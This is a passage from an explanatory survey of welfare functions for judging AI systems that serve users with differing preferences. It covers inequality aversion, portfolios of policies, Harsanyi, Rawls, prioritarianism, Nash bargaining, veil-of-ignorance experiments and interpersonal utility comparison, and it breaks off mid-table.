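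Inequality aversion also changes how the tool should guess. To maximise the average, the tool picks the user's most likely type and fills in all the remaining preferences to match. An inequality-averse tool may hedge by including some choices typical of each type, such as both museums and cafés in a holiday plan. Hedging helps because a wrong guess lowers welfare more when the user has already had several.

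In the model, the best number of questions rises and then falls as inequality aversion increases. If users vary at all within their type, there is always a small chance of meeting someone who disagrees with every guess. That person ends up with 0 points however many questions the tool asks, because each question subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. Asking questions therefore doesn't help at the extreme of inequality aversion, where only the worst-off user matters.

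When each question takes fewer points from the user, the best number of questions can keep rising with inequality aversion. In an experiment on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each question took away 0.3 points. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility but also considerable inequality. The best number rose to 9 at an inequality aversion of 5, and to 10 at an inequality aversion of 10. Asking all ten questions leaves every user with 7 points, so nobody does badly. The experiment used recorded rankings, so it doesn't show how real users would react to being asked ten questions in a row.

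### People who would be better off without the system

A welfare function compares the available systems, so a high score doesn't guarantee that people gain from using the top-scoring one unless "no system" is included in the comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* examines this problem for tools that shorten a long list of options before the user chooses. People sometimes misjudge what they would like best, so a shorter list can help them by removing options they would wrongly choose, but it can also remove the one they would have liked most.

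In one of the paper's examples, 99 percent of users share one set of preferences and 1 percent have completely different ones. The tool that maximises average welfare draws up its list entirely for the majority, which leaves the minority worse off than they would have been with the full list.

A little randomness can sometimes help, because if the tool occasionally includes an option that only the minority like, they can choose it and most other users will ignore it. The paper proves that in some cases a noisier tool leaves every type of user better off than having no tool, while a more accurate one does not. But the highest possible average always comes from a tool with no randomness, so maximizing the average can conflict with making every type better off.

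Protecting everyone may lower average welfare only modestly. In a simulation with six options, the researchers required the tool to improve on unaided choice for every type of user. The largest resulting drop in the best achievable average was from 0.989 to 0.954. They also used the sushi rankings to design a menu of three kinds out of five. Across most levels of user accuracy, the menu with the highest average welfare helped substantially fewer people than a menu designed to help as many as possible. A menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. The researchers simulated people's mistakes and derived the value of each kind of sushi from its position in the ranking.

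Making the welfare function more averse to inequality does not reliably prevent a system from harming some group. Suppose that with no system, the three groups in the invented example would have utilities of 6, 5 and 2. A would then leave the group of 30 worse off, C would leave the group of 60 worse off, and only B would make every group better off. Choosing by either the average or the minimum would therefore select a system that harms one of the groups. A developer who wants to rule this out has to check each group against the baseline separately.

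### Expected and realised utilities

Two people can agree on the function and still disagree about the winner if a system's behaviour is partly random. Suppose a tool has two users and picks one of two styles at random each day. Each style suits a different user, who gets a utility of 9 that day while the other gets 1. A fixed compromise would give both users 4 every day. The random tool gives each user an expected utility of 5, so it wins if we apply the minimum to expected utilities. But one user gets only 1 each day, so the compromise wins if we apply the minimum to each day's utilities and then average.

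The average gives the same answer whether it is applied to the results of each run or to expected utilities. For other functions, Kim and colleagues say it is generally better to use the results of each run when a single run matters most, and expected utilities when a system runs many times and its benefits accumulate. Relying on a tool for one medical question is closer to the first case, and using it for daily emails is closer to the second.

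### Reporting a verdict when p is disputed

Developers and regulators can report results without agreeing on p by giving the range of p over which each system wins and the group favoured in each range. Readers can then see which system their own view of inequality supports. A wide range doesn't by itself count in a system's favour, because people's views may not be spread evenly over the values of p.

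Testing only the average, Nash welfare and the minimum isn't enough. Suppose system X gives 30 people a utility of 3 and 70 people a utility of 10, while system Y gives 5 people a utility of 2 and 95 people a utility of 7. X scores higher on the average (7.90 to 6.75), Nash welfare (6.97 to 6.57) and the minimum (3 to 2). But Y scores higher when p is between about −4.2 and about −0.5. At p = −1, for example, Y scores 6.22 and X scores 5.88. In that range, the function weights low utilities heavily, but the 30 people at 3 under X still count for more than the five people at 2 under Y.

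The report also needs to state the utility scale, because the switching points depend on where zero is. If we added 10 to every utility in the original table, the switch from A to B would move from 0.62 to just below 0, and Nash welfare would be higher for A instead of B.

When there are many possible systems, a full list of ranges may be too long to be useful. Kim and colleagues propose a small set of policies, which they call a portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal choice for every p up to 1. A policy here is a rule for how a system acts in each situation. The developer first decides how close to optimal is close enough, say 90 percent of the best achievable score. The method then works upwards:

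1. Start at a p so low that the power mean is nearly the minimum, and find the best policy there. This policy is also good enough for every lower p.
2. Raise p for as long as the policy is sure to reach 90 percent of the best achievable score.
3. At the point where that guarantee runs out, find the best policy for the new p and add it to the set.
4. Repeat until p reaches 1.

The researchers prove a limit on the size of the set. This limit grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards, so wide differences in reward may require more policies. In practice, the sets were small. For two of their experiments, the table gives the lowest percentage of the best achievable score across all tested values of p. One experiment simulated the distribution of aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and the other used data from the Indian health programme.

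| Policies in the set | Disaster aid | Health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Choosing the values of p carefully improved the results. For disaster aid, four policies optimised for randomly chosen values reached only 88.8 percent. The percentages compare each set with the best of a limited collection of policies that the researchers had already trained, so a better policy outside the collection could lower them. In a third experiment, with a simulated taxi, a set of eight policies did worse than a set of three (87 percent against 97 percent), which the researchers attribute to randomness in training.

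Policies with nearly optimal scores can benefit different people. In the health programme, a single policy could reach 92.4 percent at every p, but the policies in one set of three affected mothers of different ages and education levels quite differently. The decision maker still has to choose one of the three, and that choice favours some people over others.

The invented example has the same problem. If we keep only one system, C is the safest choice, because it never scores below 75 percent of the best score at any p up to 1. A falls to 40 percent and B to 60 percent when p is very low. If we keep B and C, one of them always reaches at least 97 percent of the best score, but we leave out A, the first choice of 60 of the 100 people.

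## Which welfare function is best justified?

The average, Nash welfare and the minimum can each favour a different group, so a developer who picks one needs a reason that the other groups could accept. Economists and philosophers have tried to derive one welfare function from premises that seem easier to accept than the function itself. The most developed arguments support a sum of utilities, but critics have serious objections to their premises.

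### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi asked what an observer would choose for a society without knowing which member of it he would be. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) illustrates this with a poor person who recommends an income distribution that strongly favours the poor. Others cannot tell whether he recommends it out of self-interest. If he did not know his own income, self-interest could not have influenced him.

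Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person and judges this gamble by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Under system A in the invented example, the observer has a 60 percent chance of a utility of 9, a 30 percent chance of 4 and a 10 percent chance of 2. The expected utility is 6.80, which equals A's average welfare. It is 6.60 under B and 5.10 under C, so the observer picks A.

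The argument has three premises:

- The observer's preferences between gambles obey the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. These require a consistent ranking of all gambles, and they imply that replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble.
- One option is better for society than another if the observer prefers an equal chance of being each person under it.
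- When the observer imagines being a particular person, he adopts that person's preferences.

Critics have attacked all three. Not knowing who you will be is different from having an equal chance of being anyone, and an observer who forms his own probabilities may arrive at unequal ones. Mongin and Pivato point out that each such observer would then have his own welfare function, with no obvious way to choose between them. Adopting someone else's preferences is also hard. In their example, Alice can imagine some of what mattered to Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all of it. And if the observer sets aside every preference of his own, it is unclear who is making the judgement.

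### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does without the imaginary observer. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from Bergson's welfare function, whose form anyone may choose to suit their own values. Harsanyi showed that a few premises about risk leave much less freedom than that:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
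2. The preferences of the planner, who judges for society, obey them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

To see why, suppose each person gets the same expected utility from one gamble as from another. Everyone is indifferent between the two gambles, so the planner must be too. The planner's score can therefore depend only on the list of expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two systems, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities under the two systems. The planner also obeys the axioms, so the planner's score for the coin toss is halfway between the two systems' scores. For other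 odds, both the expected utilities and the score are averages weighted by the probabilities. A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights must be positive because the planner must prefer a change that benefits one person and harms nobody else.

Nash welfare fails this test. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two users gets a utility of 9 and which gets 1. Each user expects 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and a tool that always gives them 5. The geometric mean of their utilities is 3 whichever way the coin lands, and 5 with the steady tool. A planner who maximises the expected geometric mean would therefore prefer the steady tool, even though neither user does.

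In AI alignment research, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem to justify using weighted sums of utilities, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite it to justify estimating the population's average utility. The theorem supports weighted sums better than a plain average, because its premises don't require equal weights. A developer who gave each of the 10 people seven times as much weight as anyone else would choose system C and still satisfy all three premises. Equal weights need a further argument and a common scale for different people's utilities.

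The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato prove that if two people differ in both their tastes and their beliefs, but agree on at least one comparison, no planner can satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the group of 60 and the other 40 both support an update, each expecting it to suit them and not the other group. The third premise requires the planner to approve the update, although at least one group must be wrong. One response, which Greaves reports in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is that planners should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. A planner who accepts this must give up the third premise in such cases, and therefore the proof.

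### Diamond's objection about fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, objected to the second premise. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the problem with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a doctor should toss a coin instead of simply choosing one of them. But one patient gets the kidney either way, and the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets it. The planner's axioms therefore imply that tossing a coin is no better than choosing.

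The philosopher John Broome replied that the description of the results is incomplete, because losing a fair draw is not the same as being passed over by the doctor. If unfair treatment is itself bad for a person, the coin toss has a higher sum of utilities and Harsanyi's premises survive. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but say it doesn't tell us how to redescribe the results, or whether we can always do so without contradiction. Redescribing the results could also make the premises empty, since a planner could excuse almost any inconsistent choice by adding detail to their description.

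Bradley and Stefánsson explore a different reply, in which a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much to a patient as a certain kidney. Giving each patient a 50% chance then produces more total good than giving one of them the kidney for certain. This reply keeps the sum but drops the first premise, because the patients no longer judge gambles by expected utility. They find that one well-known family of alternatives to expected utility supports the coin toss only under rather special assumptions. A theory that treats chances as goods in themselves supports it more reliably.

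Diamond's objection has less force when a developer chooses one system for everybody than when a system allocates something people cannot share. In the Indian health programme, for instance, workers could telephone only a few mothers each week. If two mothers had equal needs and the planner always chose the same one, the other might reasonably object.

### The Sen-Weymark objection

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but questioned what the utilities in his theorem measure, since they come from people's choices between gambles. Mongin and Pivato give the example of someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. In that person's utility function, the step from $500 to $1,000 is larger than the step from nothing to $500. That could mean that the second $500 would improve the person's life more than the first, or that the person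 likes taking risks.

The difference can change which system wins. Suppose the numbers in the invented table measure well-being, and everyone is cautious enough to find a guaranteed 6 as attractive as a coin toss between 9 and 4. The logarithm of well-being fits these choices, since the logarithm of 6 is exactly halfway between those of 4 and 9. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of logarithms, which ranks systems exactly as Nash welfare does, so B wins instead of A. Someone who favours Nash welfare could accept every premise of the theorem if people really are this cautious.

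Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing settled whether one improvement was twice as large as another. On her account, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and the remaining dispute is about language. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. In their view, Sen's argument shows only that the utilities might not measure well-being, and several later sets of axioms connect utilities to well-being.

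Even if Greaves is right, a developer can't apply Harsanyi's theorem to just any scores. Participants in Bakker and colleagues' study rated statements on a seven-point scale of agreement. Those ratings did not come from choices between gambles, so the theorem doesn't justify adding them up.

Someone who rejects Harsanyi's interpretation can still keep part of his result. Mongin and Pivato show that the planner's ranking has the form

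f₁(U₁) + f₂(U₂) + … + fₙ(Uₙ)

where each f rises with that person's utility but need not be a straight line. This formula is separable, as the sum is. If every f is the same function of a common well-being scale, the formula can represent the average, Nash welfare and every other power mean with a finite p, but not the minimum.

### Rawls's case for the minimum

The philosopher John Rawls used a thought experiment much like Harsanyi's but reached a very different answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people in an "original position" choose principles for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their talents, wealth and place in society. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they do not assume an equal chance of being each person. Rawls argued that they should follow *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst result is best. Maximin selects C in the table.

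Rawls knew that maximin was an unusual rule and defended it only for unusual conditions: the people choosing have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and some of the alternatives could lead to results they could not accept. A choice of society's basic principles might meet these conditions, because the people choosing have to live with the result for the rest of their lives.

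Harsanyi replied in a 1975 review, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and he could die in a crash, so maximin favours the New York job however small that risk is. Harsanyi thought maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility as almost certain. In the invented example, an observer who maximises expected utility would choose C only if he thought he had more than a 40 percent chance of being among the 10, although they are only a tenth of the population.

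Rawls has a good answer to the flight example, which doesn't meet his conditions because its risks are known and small. But the same answer makes it harder to use his argument for scoring AI systems. We know that the three groups have 60, 30 and 10 members, so an observer has a basis for probabilities. If the lowest available utility is tolerable, the observer also has less reason to give up everything else to raise it.

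Rawls's principle concerned *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which people need whatever their aims are, so he was not proposing to maximise the minimum utility. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes a later wording of his principles, which requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and allows only those social and economic inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. He applied these principles to society's main institutions, which he called its "basic structure". In 1974 he added that he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

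Philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to Rawls's basic structure. Some include only institutions with legal powers of coercion, while others include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Rawls's principles more plausibly apply to an AI system that helps decide who receives benefits or bail than to one that drafts emails. Even when they apply, a Rawlsian would ask how the system affects people's rights and opportunities, which a user satisfaction score does not measure.

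Some economists have sought a position between Rawls and Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato describe an impartial observer who uses a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, which can lead to a welfare function that averages the minimum and the sum. With the mean in place of the sum, A scores 4.40, B 4.80 and C 5.05, so C still ranks first. In this example, giving the minimum half the weight is enough to outweigh a large loss in average welfare.

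### Priority for the worse off

*Prioritarianism* gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, without giving them absolute priority. Derek Parfit made the view prominent in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. He compared being badly off with being at a high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, Parfit's prioritarian gives more weight to helping people the worse their lives are going, regardless of whether others are doing better.

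The usual formula applies a function such as the square root to each person's well-being before adding, so each further point counts for less. With square roots, B narrowly beats A, and C comes last. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defended this kind of function in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) by weighing people's claims. Each person has a claim to the option that would be better for them, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. Each of the 60 would get two more points under A than under B, while under B each of the 30 would get three more and each of the 10 would get one more. The people with claims to B are also worse off, which strengthens their claims.

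Parfit distinguished this view from the belief that equality is good in itself. Suppose system D gives everyone a utility of 2. All 100 people are worse off under D than under B, but D's Atkinson index is 0, the best possible value, while B's is 0.026 at an inequality aversion of 1. Somebody who values equality for its own sake seems committed to saying that D is better than B in at least one way. Parfit called this the *levelling-down objection*. A prioritarian can say that D is worse in every way.

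Egalitarians such as the philosopher Larry Temkin reply that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone. They can call D fairer than B and still reject D, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

The objection is another reason not to choose systems by an inequality index alone, but it does little to help choose between the welfare functions, because the average, Nash welfare and the minimum all rank B above D. A prioritarian can treat a power mean with p below 1 as giving extra weight to low utilities, and an egalitarian can treat it as the average with a deduction for inequality, since it equals the average multiplied by 1 minus the Atkinson index. The generalised Gini function is harder for a prioritarian to accept, because a person's weight under it depends on how many others are worse off.

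Prioritarians also need a scale of well-being defined independently of the extra weight they give to the worse off. Without one, a sum of square roots on one scale is just a plain sum on another, and their dispute with Harsanyi disappears.

### Judging before and after chance has played out

Risk poses the most serious difficulty for prioritarians. Each day, the random tool from the previous section gives one user a utility of 9 and the other 1, while the fixed compromise gives both users 4. We can measure priority with logarithms and apply them in two ways.

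| Method | Random tool | Fixed compromise | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante*: take expected utilities, then the geometric mean | 5 | 4 | Random tool |
| *Ex post*: take the geometric mean of each day's result | 3 | 4 | Fixed compromise |

An ex post prioritarian picks the compromise, although both users prefer the random tool, which gives each an expected utility of 5. An ex ante prioritarian picks the random tool, even knowing that its result each day will rank below the compromise on the same welfare function. The sum avoids this conflict because it ranks the random tool higher both ex ante and ex post. Harsanyi's theorem generalises this example by showing that a planner who respects everyone's preferences between gambles and judges gambles by expected utility must use a weighted sum of utilities.

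Adler chose the ex post method and accepted that it can overrule everyone's preferences. One defence, which Greaves attributes to Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, is that we should decide as we would with full information. We already know that one of the two users will get only 1 today. If we knew which one, a prioritarian would choose the compromise, and it is odd to choose differently just because we don't. Others prefer the ex ante method because it respects what people want for themselves and can explain why the two kidney patients deserve an equal chance.

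### Nash's axioms

The argument for Nash welfare comes from the theory of bargaining. In 1950 John Nash considered two people who can reach any of several agreements, or lotteries between them, and who each fall back on a known baseline if they fail to agree. He proposed four conditions for a solution:

- No other agreement is a Pareto improvement on it.
- If the two people are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
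- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale makes no difference to which agreement is the solution.
- Removing other possible agreements also makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four, which is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over the baseline.

To prove this, we rescale both people's utilities so that the baseline gives each person 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1. No available agreement can then give the two people a total above 2, because a lottery mixing a small chance of such an agreement with the first one would have a product above 1, the maximum. Now suppose that every pair of utilities with a total of 2 or less were available. The two people's positions would be interchangeable, so the first two conditions would select 1 for each person. Under the fourth condition, the solution stays the same when we remove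 the pairs that are not really available. The third condition lets us return to the original scales.

In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the idea from a bargain between two people to a ranking for a whole population. They measured everyone's gains from an "origin", a state about as bad for everybody as people can imagine. They required the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, treat everyone alike, have no sudden jumps, and depend only on people's preferences over the two options being compared and the origin. These conditions lead to ranking options by the product of everyone's gains.

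The great advantage of the product is that it doesn't require knowing how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Suppose the group of 60 used a harsher scale and reported 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 9, 7 and 5. B's average would then be higher than A's, 4.5 to 4.1, although nobody's experience had changed. The Nash scores would all fall by the same proportion, so their order wouldn't change.

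The main objection is that the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the 60 could get a utility of 4 without any of the three systems, while everyone else would get 0. The geometric mean of the gains is then 4.27 for A, 3.87 for B and 1.94 for C. A replaces B as the winner because each point now makes a larger proportional difference to the gains of the 60. People with a good alternative get the system they prefer more often, which is realistic in bargaining but hard to defend as fair. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin avoids rewarding people for their alternatives, but someone still has to set each person's zero.

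### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what rational people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and researchers have since tested what people do choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, 2,101 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. Participants believed a larger harvest would earn them a larger bonus. In most of the studies, they believed the other three players were human, though all three were bots.

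The participant chose how an AI assistant would help the group. One principle was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields. The other was to help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before they knew which field they would get, while a control group already knew. The table compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, where odds are the chance of making that choice divided by the chance of not making it.

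| Study | People recruited | What was special about it | Odds behind the veil relative to control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral names, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No clear difference |

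The two largest studies give the most precise estimates, which suggest that the veil a little more than doubles the odds. Gabriel and McKee's blog post *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023) says the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, but their paper reports no clear effect in the fifth. Participants in that study saw charts of the results without a description of the principles, and the researchers suggest that people need a verbal description to reason about fairness. The words "most disadvantaged" may also have hinted at the approved answer. Both groups saw those words in the other studies, so the wording can't explain the difference by itself, but it may have had more influence on people with no personal stake.

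After the game, the researchers assigned each participant a new field, which gave some a selfish reason to switch principles, and asked which principle they would choose if they played again. In the second study, among those who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 percent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the control group kept it. The second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

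The studies also bear on Harsanyi's objection that maximin assumes extreme caution. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2 percent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that fairness mattered more than caution. The comparison is a little unequal, though, because they measured risk attitudes with a general questionnaire but took the mentions of fairness from people's explanations of the choice they had just made, and people often justify a choice after the fact. In the fourth study, participants behind the veil still favoured the disadvantaged positions, although they knew that no other humans could benefit. That result fits a wish to protect themselves at least as well as it fits a concern for others.

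Participants had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues call the second "prioritarian", but they define it as maximising the minimum, which is closer to Rawls's view than to Parfit's. Someone mildly averse to inequality might choose it as readily as someone who cares only about the worst-off person. Weidinger and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people supported a guaranteed floor combined with maximisation, an option that the harvesting game did not include. Reasoning behind the veil doesn't always lead people to favour the worst-off. Karen Huang and colleagues reported in 2019 that it made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

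Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence cannot settle what is right. Even if most people would choose maximin behind a veil, Harsanyi could say that they reason badly about risk. But a developer has to choose some function, and users have more reason to accept one that people like them chose without knowing whom it would favour. For that purpose, an experiment would have to offer options like A, B and C and vary the gains and losses to find out how much people will take from the many to help the few. It would also need participants from every country where people use the system.

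## What counts as welfare, and can it be compared between people?

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about both what to measure and how to combine it across people. Harsanyi derived utilities from people's choices between gambles, while Rawls compared people by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth. AI developers seldom have either kind of data. They use what they can collect, such as ratings, and the same number may not represent the same level of welfare for two people. How much this matters depends on the welfare function used to combine the numbers.

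### What researchers use as utility

The simplest way to find out how well a system serves people is to ask them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to a selection of 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. One of their measures of welfare is a model's average rating. A slider lets people show how strongly they feel. But participants rated the answers during the conversation, so the ratings can't reflect whether the advice later turned out to be good.

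Their other measure is how often people choose a model, meaning they rate its first answer above its rivals'. In the three-system example, A would score 60 percent, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. This measure ignores how badly a system serves the people who don't choose it. If A gave the 30 people who choose B a utility of 0 instead of 4, it would still score 60 percent. The measure also ignores second choices, so B gets no credit for being the second choice of the other 70 people.

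A reward model's predicted scores leave out whatever its training data left out, and they add new errors. Training data made up of pairwise choices lack much of the information about how strongly people feel. Rosenfeld and Xu note that most alignment research maximises a single reward function, which in effect assumes that an answer is worth the same to everyone who receives it.

A more recent measure of a person's welfare is how accurately a model predicts their preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide whose opinions to collect when human feedback is scarce and a model must guess the rest. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent chance that a person prefers the first of two answers. The error is 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the person does prefer it and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if not. The person's utility is 1 minus the average error. A high utility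 means the training data describe what the person wants, but a system trained on the data might still not provide it. The measure also gives every comparison equal weight, whether it concerns the tone of a joke or a medical question.

Measured outcomes, such as exam results, don't rely on people's opinions. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that uses a model to decide which students get help with an exam they need to graduate. Counting passes shows whether the help worked, but it leaves out how much each student gains from passing. Somebody also has to decide that passing is the outcome that matters.

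### When people prefer what does not help them

Different measures of welfare fit different ideas of what welfare is. On a *hedonic* view, a person's welfare is how good their experiences feel. On a *desire-satisfaction* view, it is getting what they want. On an *objective-list* view, some things, such as health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. A student might most want a tutoring system that writes the essay, most enjoy one that chats, and learn most from one that asks hard questions. Scores based on each view could therefore all be accurate and still rank the systems differently.

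Ding and colleagues suggest that a teaching assistant designed for guided practice might give extra weight to users who prefer Socratic questioning to brief answers. A designer who did this because questioning teaches more would be relying on an objective view of welfare, but expressing it as a welfare weight. Students who want brief answers would have less influence, although some of them might gain the most from being questioned.

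Kirk and colleagues warn that people who are short-sighted or lack information may prefer things that are bad for them. Their example is people who want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. In their data, answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" received lower ratings, while longer answers and those that ended with a question received higher ones. Such features explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings. The researchers didn't check whether the answers helped anyone, so the study shows why ratings and benefits might differ but not how often they do.

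People's preferences can also vary with how researchers ask about them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants, before their conversations with language models, how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. These answers correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a model. The researchers suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may explain the difference. A developer who wants to satisfy preferences has to decide whether to count the qualities people say they value beforehand or the reasons they give for their choices.

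Preferences can also adapt to poor treatment. Suppose the 10 people in the smallest group are so used to bad service that they rate A, B and C at 7, 7.5 and 8 instead of 2, 3 and 6. The lowest utility is now 4 under A, 7 under B and 5 under C, so the minimum ranks B first instead of C. The systems serve the 10 no better than before, but because low expectations raised their ratings, they lose C, the system they prefer.

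Some preferences are about other people, and Sen showed in 1970 that satisfying them can conflict with letting people run their own lives. In his example, Lewd and Prude are deciding who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer that Prude read it instead. An AI user might want a system to refuse other people's requests. A developer could leave such preferences out of the scores, but the scores would no longer measure how fully users get what they want.

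### The problem of comparing people

Even if everyone agreed on what welfare is, we would still need a way to compare it between people. The economist Lionel Robbins declared such comparisons meaningless in 1935 (recounted in Roberts 2006, *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*). Under system C, each of the 10 has a utility of 6 and each of the 60 has 5. Robbins would have asked what observation could show that the 10 are better off. We can check two thermometers against each other by putting both in the same water. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that utility has no such "outside thing" for two people to measure (quoted in Caradonna and Raines 2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*).

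Harsanyi's impartial observer compares welfare between people by imagining being each person in turn. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that in his aggregation theorem, these comparisons enter through the weights on each person's utility, so a planner who chooses equal weights has already made them.

Sen thought that Robbins asked for too much precision. He observed that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't say by how much. Roberts adds that a comparison can be meaningful even when we lack the information to make it. In that case, it makes sense to estimate it.

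How hard it is to compare welfare between people depends partly on what welfare consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that comparisons are hardest to justify for feelings, which only the person having them can experience. Objective goods such as knowledge are easier to compare, since a teacher can give two students the same test, but the same mark may not be worth the same to both students.

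### What each welfare function requires

Economists distinguish three kinds of comparison:

- A comparison of *levels* says that one person is better off than another.
- A comparison of *units* says how large one person's gain is relative to another's.
- A comparison with *zero* says whether a person is above or below some meaningful point, such as being no better off than without the system.

To find out which functions a given kind of comparison allows, we ask which changes to the scores would preserve the real information. If only units are comparable, for example, we can add a different constant to each person's scores without changing that information, so a function that relies only on comparable units must rank the systems in the same order before and after.

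Scores that can't be compared between people are of little use, even if each person's own scale is cardinal. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. One of the 60 rates A at 9 and B at 7. We can turn these into 100 and 1, or any other two numbers in the same order, by choosing a new zero and unit for that person's scale. If we must rank A and B using only people's scores for those two systems, we therefore can't use the size of the gap, only each person's ranking, and rankings are what led to Arrow's impossibility.

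Roberts summarises what becomes possible with more information, assuming that the ranking must respect unanimous preferences and consider two options at a time. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only units of utility can be compared between people, systems must be ranked by a weighted sum of utilities, apart from ties. If everyone must count equally, the sum is unweighted.

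If only utility levels can be compared between people and everyone counts equally, systems must be ranked by the utility of the person at a fixed position from worst off to best off, such as the median or the best-off person. If people with lower utility must also count at least as much as those with higher utility, that position must be the worst off, so systems are ranked by their minimum utility.

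The table gives the requirements for the functions in the three-system example. The last row is for scores above zero.

| Welfare function | What must be meaningful | Change that never affects the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Comparable units | Adding a different constant to each person's scores |
| Minimum | Comparable levels | Any change to the scale that keeps scores in order and is the same for everyone |
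| Nash welfare | A zero for each person | Multiplying each person's scores by a different positive number |
| Other power means with finite p below 1 | Comparable units and a common zero | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number |

*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that the claim that social choice requires comparing welfare between people is false on a narrow reading but well supported on a broader one. The wording matters for Nash welfare, for example, which needs a zero point for each person but no comparison of levels or units between people.

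We can test these requirements by changing the scales in the three-system example without changing how well anyone is served.

| Change to the scores | Average picks | Nash welfare picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
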